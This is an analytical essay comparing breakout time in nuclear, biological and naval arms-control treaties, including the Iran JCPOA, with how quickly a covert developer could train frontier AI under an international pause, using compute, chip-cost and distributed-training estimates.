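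He argued that the useful thing to know about a country is how many nuclear weapons it could produce by a given date. He compared this to the Swiss army, having once written that Switzerland does not really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The United States took about five years to build its first two nuclear weapons. He thought India, which had since built its own, might need a few weeks or less to produce more. He argued that no treaty could remove that ability, and that a "responsible" government would keep some material hidden in case of war, if only because it had to assume that other responsible governments were doing so.

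Once a major war seemed likely, all the countries would hurry to rearm. The first to succeed might use its few bombs on its enemies' laboratories and stores of material while it built more. It might instead threaten to use them unless its enemies let in teams to find and dismantle their facilities, or it might strike at their leaders. Schelling allowed for a better outcome, in which the countries agreed to rearm together under the existing inspectors until each had just enough weapons to deter the others. But he expected a dozen or so countries to keep and practice plans for rapid rearmament and for attacks on each other's facilities, and he wrote that in such a world "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis".

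This argument rests on scenarios, and there is no group of former nuclear powers on which to test it. Schelling said he hoped there were good answers to his questions. Some of his evidence counts against the argument. He counted about eight wars since 1945 in which one side had nuclear weapons, and that side never used them. This suggests that governments don't always use the most powerful weapon available, although few of those wars threatened the survival of the nuclear-armed country.

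### Deterrence without weapons

The American writer Jonathan Schell drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. In *The Abolition* (1984), he accepted that nobody could abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, and proposed to use that knowledge to keep the peace. States would destroy their weapons but remain ready to rebuild them. A cheat would have a monopoly only until its victims had rebuilt, and would then face retaliation as it does today. Schell would also have allowed defences against nuclear attack, which would be more useful against a few hidden bombs than against an arsenal of thousands.

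Schelling had a similar idea. He wrote in 2009 that countries might deter each other from rearming by making it known that they would promptly rearm in response. But he added that the response might be a rush to build a weapon for use against the other side's nuclear facilities. He therefore thought the ability to rebuild, which Schell expected to calm a rival, might make a country's facilities the first target.

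Bollfrass (2009), another supporter of disarmament, replied to Schelling more directly in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, arguing that a handful of bombs would not let one country rule the others. Following the writer Ward Wilson, he argued that destroying cities does not win wars. Union troops burned Atlanta and captured Richmond in the American Civil War, but the war ended only when they surrounded the Confederate armies. A government that accepted this would be less tempted to rebuild in a crisis and less frightened when a rival did. The argument is fair against the idea that a few bombs would force an immediate surrender, but it is weaker against Schelling's scenario in which the first bombs fall on the enemy's rebuilding facilities, because a dozen laboratories are a much smaller target than an army.

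Bollfrass also argued that Schelling assumed today's rivalries would persist in a disarmed world, even though states could not have disarmed without overcoming them. By the time the major powers gave up their last weapons, they would have improved their relations and set up a system for answering violations quickly with conventional forces. Other critics similarly argued that governments would disarm in small steps, taking each one only if they thought it would not make them less safe.

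This may well describe how the world would get to zero nuclear weapons, but an agreement also has to survive later changes of government and new disputes. Relations between Washington and Moscow were better in 2009 than they have been since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and both still know how to build a bomb. Enforcing the agreement with conventional forces is also difficult, because fighting a major power could start a war that sets off a race to rearm.

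The two also disagreed about who could cheat. Bollfrass thought that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon, whereas Schelling assumed that every major power could. If Bollfrass is right, the problem is mostly between the United States and Russia, which also have the most to fear from each other.

### When a small head start is decisive

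Some simple arithmetic helps to separate the cases in which Schell's idea works from those in which it does not. Suppose a cheat starts to rebuild in secret and the honest state starts as soon as it finds out. Then

cheat's lead = detection delay + honest state's rebuilding time − cheat's rebuilding time.

| Situation | Cheat needs | Detection delay | Honest state needs | Cheat's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
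| Both rebuild slowly | 12 months | 2 months | 12 months | 2 months |
| Both rebuild quickly | 3 months | 2 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| The cheat has a hidden stock | 3 months | 2 months | 12 months | 11 months |
| Sabotage delays the honest state | 12 months | 2 months | 18 months | 8 months |

When both sides rebuild at the same speed, the cheat's lead equals the detection delay, whether rebuilding takes a year or three months. A short breakout time is therefore less dangerous when both sides have it, provided that a two-month lead is not enough to win and the honest state's facilities survive. If a cheat would need a four-month lead to build enough bombs to disable its rival, the first two situations in the table are stable and the last two are not.

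The timing condition applies to responses meant to stop a cheater before it finishes. It doesn't conflict with Schell's deterrent, in which the other parties let the cheater finish and then match it.

Keeping a deterrent safe from attack is difficult. By Schelling's account, the United States needed a couple of decades to make its nuclear forces reasonably secure, partly by spreading out its missiles so that one enemy weapon could destroy at most one. He objected to storing warheads away from their missiles because an enemy could then disable a weapon by destroying the missile, the warhead or the transport between them. A country that had only the ability to rebuild its weapons could be attacked at even more points, from its laboratories to its stores of material.

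Gan applies a version of this test to AI. If two countries are equally capable and passing the other is enough to be decisive, a country that cheats wins as soon as it starts, so monitoring cannot deter it. An agreement between equals can work only if a breakout needs a substantial lead to be decisive. At the monitoring costs in Gan's example, an agreement cannot begin if a six-month lead is decisive, but it can if the decisive lead is twelve months.

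An honest state that starts out ahead has more time, because the cheat must first catch up. The amount of extra time depends on the cheat's compute. If the follower relies only on its own research, an agreement can begin when the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead if both have equal compute, or at least 4.9 months ahead if the follower has a quarter as much as the leader. In both cases, the window then narrows during the pause as compute grows.

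A leader that is overtaken does not necessarily lose, however. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the level at which the leader stopped. Even if the leader does nothing for the full 36 months of the pause, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, about four months after it restarts. Cheating is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to disable the leader's data centres.

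If one country cheats on a nuclear agreement, another can restore a kind of balance by building its own bombs, because they still deter the first. With superintelligence, the first country to build it might be able to prevent the second from doing so, even with a lead of only a few weeks. MIRI's researchers would also object that a second superintelligence would only add to the danger. On either view, the honest states have to stop a cheat before it finishes, so the timing condition applies in full.

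If the advantage from crossing the limit grows more gradually, Schell's argument is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Under Plan A, the honest parties would keep most of the world's chips running in licensed data centres, while a covert project would have only the chips it had hidden. The honest parties could restart development with far more compute and might overtake the cheat. But the data centres would be large and every party would know where they were, so they would be among the first things a cheat with a temporary lead might try to destroy.

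## Breakout time in earlier treaties

Nuclear diplomats can estimate breakout time because they know roughly how much material a bomb needs and can count the machines that produce it. They relied on these estimates most heavily in the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran's 2015 deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

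### The enrichment calculation

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb. Weapons normally use uranium with about 90%. To raise the share, a plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in centrifuges, which separate out the slightly heavier atoms. Engineers measure this effort in separative work units, or SWU. The time needed to produce material for one bomb is

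SWU needed for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year).

According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, Iran would need about 4,000 SWU to make one bomb from natural uranium. This assumes that the bomb's core contains 16 kg of uranium metal and that making it takes 20 kg of enriched uranium, because some is lost in processing. The JCPOA allowed Iran to operate 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest model, the IR-1, which had averaged 0.79 SWU a year each. Together they could do almost 4,000 SWU a year, so enriching enough uranium for one bomb would take about twelve months.

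A plant that starts with partly enriched uranium has much less enriching left to do. Natural uranium contains about 140 other uranium atoms for each atom of uranium-235. That number falls to about 28 at 3.5% enrichment, a typical level for reactor fuel, to four at 20%, and to less than one at 60%. The table shows how long the same 5,060 centrifuges would need with each starting material. The 20% row uses the work per kilogram from the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, and the 60% row uses an estimate from Lincy and Milhollin's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2025).

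| Starting material | Work for one bomb | Time with 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4,000 SWU | 12 months |
| Uranium at 3.5% | 955 SWU | 2.9 months |
| Uranium at 20% | about 350 SWU | about 1 month |
| Uranium at 60% | 96 SWU | about 9 days |

The sources differ slightly on how much uranium-235 stays behind in the waste, but this matters far less than the starting material.

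The JCPOA therefore capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges. Iran could keep 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to at most 3.67%, while a bomb would have required 1,053 kg enriched to 3.5%. In November 2015, Iran had 8,306 kg. If the deal had limited only the centrifuges, Iran would have been about three months from having enough material for a bomb.

The twelve-month estimate also depended on assumptions that experts disputed. Some thought a moderately skilled team could build a bomb with 7 kg of uranium, which would cut the time to about five months. International inspectors use a quantity larger than 16 kg for planning, and the Washington Institute estimates that producing it would take about 5,000 SWU, or fifteen months with the same machines.

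Iran also had about 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m centrifuges in storage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* reports that American officials arrived at a breakout time of twelve months by assuming that Iran would not reinstall them. At the 4 SWU a year that Lincy and Milhollin assume for each IR-2m, the stored centrifuges would have doubled Iran's enrichment capacity and halved its breakout time once they were running.

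### Enough material and a usable weapon

All these figures measure the time to accumulate enough enriched gas. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble it with the other components and fit the weapon to a missile. This would take several months or longer. Countries that build nuclear weapons usually test them, and other governments would very likely detect a test. The association also doubts that Iran would break its obligations for one untested bomb.

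When the JCPOA negotiations ended, US intelligence thought Iran would need about a year to complete the steps in building a weapon other than producing the fissile material, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Iran could produce the material and work on the other steps at the same time, so the time to a weapon was whichever took longer. On that reasoning, cutting enrichment time from a year to a week would still leave Iran about a year from a bomb if it started both on the same day.

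But Iran could start them at different times. Lincy and Milhollin point out that a state can make the other components on a laboratory scale, which is hard to detect. It could finish them in secret and enrich the uranium last. Of these steps, inspectors are best placed to detect enrichment at known plants, but if it takes a week, they have at most a week to detect it.

The twelve-month estimate also left out secret plants, although US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant than to divert material from an inspected site. Better centrifuges make a secret plant easier to hide. Lincy and Milhollin estimated that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges could fit in a space about twice the size of an ice hockey rink and produce enough material for a bomb from natural uranium in four months. The same number of newer IR-6 centrifuges could do so in two and a half months.

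### From the agreement to the war

President Trump withdrew the United States from the JCPOA in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019. It started installing IR-2m centrifuges at its main enrichment plant in 2020, stopped allowing the extra monitoring that the deal required in February 2021, and began enriching uranium to 60% that April.

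Estimates of the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb fell accordingly. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (Albright and Burkhard, 2020) gives the estimate for February 2020. The Washington Institute gives the pre-deal estimate, and the Congressional Research Service reports the official estimates for the other dates.

| Date | Time to produce material for one bomb |
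|---|---|
| Before the JCPOA | 2 to 3 months |
| Under the JCPOA | at least 12 months |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months |
| March 2022 | as little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | probably less than 1 week |

By May 2025, Iran had enough uranium enriched to 60% for up to eight bombs, and its main plants could perform about 130 separative work units (SWU) of enrichment a day. That capacity was about twelve times what the JCPOA had allowed, but starting from 60% material instead of natural uranium cut the enrichment work for each bomb by a factor of about forty. The stockpile had therefore shortened breakout time more than the added centrifuge capacity had.

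In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders, and the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. US intelligence had reported in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* reports that American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the first strikes. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported early assessments suggesting that the attacks might have delayed Iran by only a few months. The attacks did not eliminate Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

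Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) left after the strikes. The UN reimposed sanctions on Iran later that year, and Iran then stopped carrying out an agreement to let inspectors back, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association says there was then no evidence of Iranian nuclear activity that posed an imminent threat. After two months of war, US intelligence still thought Iran was roughly a year from a bomb, according to a Reuters report cited in Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026).

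In November 2026 the IAEA still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% was or what condition it was in (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). It had also never inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began (Weiss, 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*). The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). American and Iranian officials both say that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but inspectors cannot check this.

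### Breakout time and politics in the Iranian case

The United States left the JCPOA when Iran's breakout time was at its longest and inspectors had good access, so a short breakout time did not end the deal. Breakout time was relevant to one of Trump's objections, which was that the limits would expire. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated from Iran's unpublished enrichment plan that the time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. That was still about a decade away when Trump withdrew, so it hardly explains his urgency.

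For about three years after that, Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb within weeks, but it did not. Lincy and Milhollin say that no country has ever diverted inspected material and rushed to build a weapon, probably because doing so would risk discovery and invite an attack. This is somewhat reassuring, since a government needs a reason to break out as well as the ability. Iran may also have lacked a working design for the rest of the weapon.

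But the short breakout time did make Iran's position more dangerous. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes how Iranian officials threatened in 2024 to build a bomb if Israel attacked important targets. Israel attacked some of them anyway. As Iran's allies and missile forces weakened, its leaders made fewer threats and quietly continued research useful for a weapon. That research became a key factor in Israel's decision to strike. Schelling had expected that the ability to build weapons quickly would attract this kind of attack.

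Israel had also become willing to take greater risks after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and by late 2024 it had destroyed Iran's best air defences. Iran's short breakout time gave Israel a motive to attack, but the loss of those defences made an attack much easier. It is hard to tell from one case whether Israel would have attacked if Iran had been equally close to a bomb but better defended.

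The case also supports Coe and Vaynman's argument that inspection can expose a state to attack. Military action followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months, and Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover. Whether or not the accusation is fair, it gives Iran a reason to keep inspectors out.

Returning to the JCPOA's old limits would not have restored Iran's original breakout time. State Department officials said the breakout time under a revived deal would have been less than a year, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. Engineers keep such knowledge even when an agreement requires their country to remove machines and ship uranium abroad.

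### How the IAEA decides how often to inspect

The IAEA plans inspections around "conversion time", a narrower measure than breakout time. It is the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built the necessary facilities and tested the other components. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives the conversion times below. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the matching timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

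| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in compounds such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors visit more often where nuclear material could be made into a weapon more quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can allow more time to detect diversion in countries where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear activity.

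Cochran thinks the shortest conversion time is realistic. By his reconstruction, American scientists made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He is puzzled that the goal is to detect missing material of this kind within a month, since a state could finish the parts before then. Even the conversion time would be too short for diplomacy, or for the IAEA's staff to write a report and its board to take the matter to the Security Council. Cochran adds that limited money and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals require.

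The goals therefore fail the timing condition for the most dangerous materials, even before counting the time needed to respond. They still have some value as a deterrent, because a state that expects to be discovered within a month has to plan for the consequences. The IAEA calls this effect essentially impossible to quantify. The JCPOA instead lengthened breakout time by keeping Iran's uranium in a form that would take longer to use in a weapon.

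### A secret programme and an open withdrawal

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, one of its senior officials, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was cheating too.

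In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected a violation, but Western scientists argued about the evidence for years. Britain and the United States obtained a detailed account of the weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

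The detection delay was therefore about fourteen years, from when the convention took effect until Pasechnik's defection. The programme went undetected for that long even though it employed tens of thousands of people. Even a breakout time of ten years would have been too short to protect the other parties. They remained safe because biological weapons did not give Moscow a decisive advantage over countries with nuclear weapons. Parties to a ban on superintelligence could not count on a similar safeguard.

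Japan left the naval treaties openly. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3, and a party had to give two years' notice to withdraw. Japan wanted parity, failed to get it and gave notice in December 1934. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship of its time, in November 1937 and put it into service in December 1941, seven years after giving notice.

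The other parties had time to respond, and the United States put the new battleship *North Carolina* into service eight months before the *Yamato*. The *North Carolina* was much smaller, however, and Japan had hidden the *Yamato*'s true size. The long warning did not prevent war either. Japanese planners expected their navy to be strongest relative to the American one around the end of 1941, before the ships Congress had ordered in 1940 were ready. The American response gave Japan a reason to strike early, which is the problem of shifting power that Fearon and Powell described.

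### START and New START

The United States and Russia went further than the naval powers by inspecting each other's weapons. The 1991 START treaty required them to exchange data and allow visits to missile and bomber bases. It expired in December 2009, and inspections stopped for over a year until its successor, New START, took effect. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and provided for on-site checks, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

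Those checks ended well before the treaty did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Russia says it also offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but received no answer.

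Either country could now add stored warheads to its existing missiles, which would be much quicker than building new ones. New START did not limit stored warheads. Both governments accepted this because each had enough weapons to retaliate even if the other added more. An agreement with a limit of zero has no such margin, so a year's gap between AI treaties could be far more serious.

### What carries over to AI

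The same basic calculation applies to AI, with computation in place of enrichment work and chips in place of centrifuges. A trained model is a little like a stock of enriched uranium, because a rogue actor who starts with one needs less computation than one who starts from nothing. But a rogue actor can copy a model, so inspectors may not know how many copies to look for, whereas the IAEA at least knows that it is looking for 440.9 kg of uranium.

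Uranium enrichment and AI chips both have civilian uses, which makes them harder to limit. By the Wisconsin Project's figures, a plant that could fuel Iran's one large power reactor could also produce material for about 25 bombs a year. Iran did not need such a plant because Russia supplied the fuel, so the JCPOA could set a low limit on enrichment without cutting Iran's electricity supply. An AI agreement could not set an equally low limit on working chips without disrupting their many civilian uses.

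Secret data centres may be easier to find than secret enrichment plants because they use more power. A centrifuge plant that can make a bomb's worth of uranium each year needs less than 100 kilowatts, according to an analysis by Marvin Miller that Cochran quotes. That is enough to run fewer than 150 H100 chips, even without counting the power for cooling, and a serious covert AI project would need thousands of chips.

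The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that the work needed for a bomb does not change. Enriching 20 kg of uranium to 90% takes as many separative work units (SWU) today as it did in 2015. Centrifuges have improved, and Iran's IR-6 does about eight times the work of an IR-1, but inspectors can count the new machines and adjust their estimate of breakout time. With AI, better algorithms reduce the work itself. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed falls by two thirds each year. A covert project that would take twelve months today would, on the same chips, take four months if it began next year and less than six weeks if it began the year after.

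## How long a rogue developer would need, and what cheaper chips change

A covert project that trains its own model needs at least as long as its chips take to complete the training run:

training time = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation).

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second it can perform in theory, and its utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. The H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second.

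### The worked case

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On 10,000 H100s, a run of this size takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

or about four years. On 100,000 H100s, it takes just under five months. The table adds the training ceiling in the MIRI draft and a run five times the size of Grok 4's.

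| H100s | 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years | 200 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years | 20 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |

A project with 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's ceiling in three days, but it would then need four years to match Grok 4. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling so low to create this margin.

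An open breakout could be much faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A government that seized a fleet that size and used all of it for one run could repeat Grok 4's training in little more than a week. In practice it would probably need somewhat longer, because OpenAI rents its chips from several companies in many places.

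The four-year figure is rough. Epoch AI separately estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours. Together, its two estimates imply that xAI's chips each did about 5.6 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, 10,000 chips would finish the run in 2.8 years. Both estimates rely largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 15% to 35% for Chinese companies using the H800, which matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and slower links between chips. At 15%, the run would take almost eleven years. A covert project that had to use whatever chips it could smuggle might be closer to that end of the range.

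There seems to be no public estimate of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on real office tasks, but gives no training compute figure for either. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend held, the largest runs of mid-2026 would be around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the figure used in the last column of the table. Individual models can depart from the trend. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

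### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers only the final training run. Before starting it, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for 9.6% of total spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, had disclosed their spending when they went public.

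Spending on compute is roughly proportional to chip time, so a project with OpenAI's ratio would need about ten times as much chip time as the final run alone. On 100,000 chips, a model of Grok 4's size would then take about four years instead of five months. With MiniMax's ratio, it would take 21 months.

Some training runs also fail. If engineers had to repeat a quarter of a four-year run, it would take five years. The engineers would need experience with training at this scale, and a state that moved its best engineers to a secret site would have to explain where they had gone.

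The chips also need electricity, about 13 megawatts on average for 10,000 H100s and 130 megawatts for 100,000. These figures use Epoch's method for Grok 4, which starts with the H100's maximum of 700 watts, roughly doubles it for other equipment, adds a fifth for cooling and power losses, and assumes average use is three quarters of the total. xAI generated most of its power for Grok 4 with mobile gas turbines, so a rogue developer would not necessarily have to wait for a grid connection.

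AI systems that do research could shorten the work before the final run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. This figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went. A covert project would also have to divide its hidden chips between running agents and training models. But agents would reduce the number of people who had to keep the secret, which may matter more to a cheat than to an ordinary company.

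### Reaching the frozen frontier and going beyond it

An agreement holds the leading developers at some level of capability, the frozen frontier. A rogue actor that starts below this level must first catch up, which is easier than making the original advance. Denain and Wu point out that followers can learn from publications and rumours, train on the output of leading models, or benefit from knowing that something is possible. Followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax's split between experiments and final runs fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

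A developer going beyond the frontier has to find out what works, and would probably divide its compute between experiments and final training runs in something like OpenAI's ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that the forbidden system needs five times Grok 4's compute and that final runs take up 9.6% of the project's chip time. The whole project would take about twenty years on 100,000 H100s, or about two years on a million. By contrast, a follower that knew exactly how to build Grok 4 could match it in five months on 100,000 H100s.

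How much of this work remains depends on who is cheating. For a party that was already at the frontier when it signed, breakout time is only the time needed to go further. A non-state group or a state outside the agreement would usually have to catch up first, unless it stole a finished model. Catching up would give such a state nothing that the leaders do not already have, but it could still be dangerous if the frozen models were good at, for example, helping people build weapons.

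The twenty-year figure is not very reassuring. It assumes that methods stay as they are and that AI systems contribute no more to research than they did at OpenAI in 2024, and the fivefold increase is a guess.

### Performance per dollar and per watt

Chips keep improving, so breakout time on a fixed budget gets shorter each year. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

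Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a slower long-run trend, a doubling about every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. The 49% figure is also an imperfect guide to what a rogue actor would pay. It uses peak speeds and the price of the chip without its server, and it counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

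Energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year, as Rahman (2024) reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which means it doubles every two years. Epoch's newer overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would mean about 29% a year. The overview also reports that Nvidia's B200 chip from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020, which fits the lower figure better.

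Performance per chip has grown faster than either, at about 60% a year since 2015, and is the figure that matters for a smuggler who can move only a limited number of chips. The table repeats the Grok 4 calculation after five years of each trend, starting from the H100.

| What the project holds constant | Annual improvement | Improvement after five years | Time, starting from 10,000 H100s | Time, starting from 100,000 H100s |
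|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the chips | none | none | 4 years | 5 months |
| Electricity | 40% | 5.4 times | 9 months | 27 days |
| Money spent on chips | 49% | 7.3 times | 6.5 months | 20 days |
| Number of chips | 60% | 10.5 times | 4.5 months | 2 weeks |

With Epoch's confidence interval, the 6.5 months could be anywhere from about four to ten months, and on the slower long-run trend it would be a year. All these figures are far below four years. A treaty whose inspectors needed a year to find a secret project of this kind would be safe at first but might not be five years later, even if algorithms had not improved.

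A buyer can already get part of this five-year gain, because the H100 dates from 2022. According to Epoch's price data, Nvidia's GB300 offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 at the end of 2025. The money for 10,000 H100s would therefore have bought enough GB300s to finish the run in about 20 months.

Steady improvement can also make a long run worth delaying. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomic, given the trends in hardware, algorithms and budgets, because a developer that starts later can finish sooner. On the 49% hardware trend alone, a project facing a four-year run would finish soonest by waiting about 14 months and then buying better chips, which would save about four months overall. So a government that learned of a project with no chips running could not safely assume that the project had stalled.

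### Who could afford the run

Epoch estimates that Grok 4's final training run cost about $490 million, assuming a rental price of around $2 per H100-hour. If the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, the same run would cost about $67 million in five years, less than some companies already spend on models that anyone can download. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the most recent of these open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train.

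A rogue developer might be unable to rent chips, because the owners of licensed data centres would want to know what it was training. At the 2025 price of about $26,000 each, 10,000 H100s would cost $260 million and 100,000 would cost $2.6 billion, not counting servers and buildings. Five years later, chips with the same total performance as these two clusters would cost about $35 million and $350 million. Almost any government can already afford the smaller cluster, so for most governments the price of the chips would matter less than whether anyone would sell them without reporting the sale.

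Rising budgets increase the number of possible developers. Epoch AI projected that, if trends continued, there would be about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. One company may train several of these models, so there would be fewer developers than models. An agreement might stop the trend, which depends on companies competing to build larger models.

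The stock of chips gives another rough idea of how many organisations could attempt such a run. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. This total counts chips sold, some of which were not yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the conversion compares peak speeds on paper, so real capacity could differ.

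A cluster of 100,000 H100s was thus less than 1% of the world's stock. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that stock at the end of 2025. The remaining 29% was enough for more than forty clusters of 100,000. Because most of these chips were spread among smaller owners, far fewer than forty organisations had 100,000 each, but a government could combine the holdings of companies on its territory.

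World computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it grew at that rate for two more years and the five companies' share stayed the same, there would be enough chips outside those companies for almost 300 such clusters. But the companies' share has been rising, and growth may slow. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with sixfold in 2023, and it expects a memory shortage to hold back production through 2027.

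### Training on scattered hardware

A rogue developer might try to avoid buying a large cluster by linking many small ones. In ordinary training, the chips exchange far more data as they adjust the model's weights than a home internet connection can handle, but researchers have found ways to exchange much less. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training over the internet that uses one such method to cut the traffic between successive parts of a model about a hundredfold.

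The system's developers tested it in a training run that anyone could join. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The developers also supplied a few machines. The model learned about as well as it would have in a data centre, even though contributors' machines sometimes failed.

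By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so this run used roughly 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took almost 20,000 times as much compute. At the same pace, the volunteers would have needed more than 2,000 years to do that much.

Other groups have trained larger models over the internet. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion weights and Consilience 40 billion, and both runs accepted only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest of these models, which has 72 billion weights and was trained in a run open to anyone. The model scored about as well as models of similar size from ordinary data centres, although those models were trained with different data and methods. Astral Codex Ten puts the largest successful run of this kind at about 0.1% of frontier scale and says it used dedicated AI chips in different places. Epoch AI also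 found that the largest internet-trained models it examined had used about a thousandth as much compute as frontier models.

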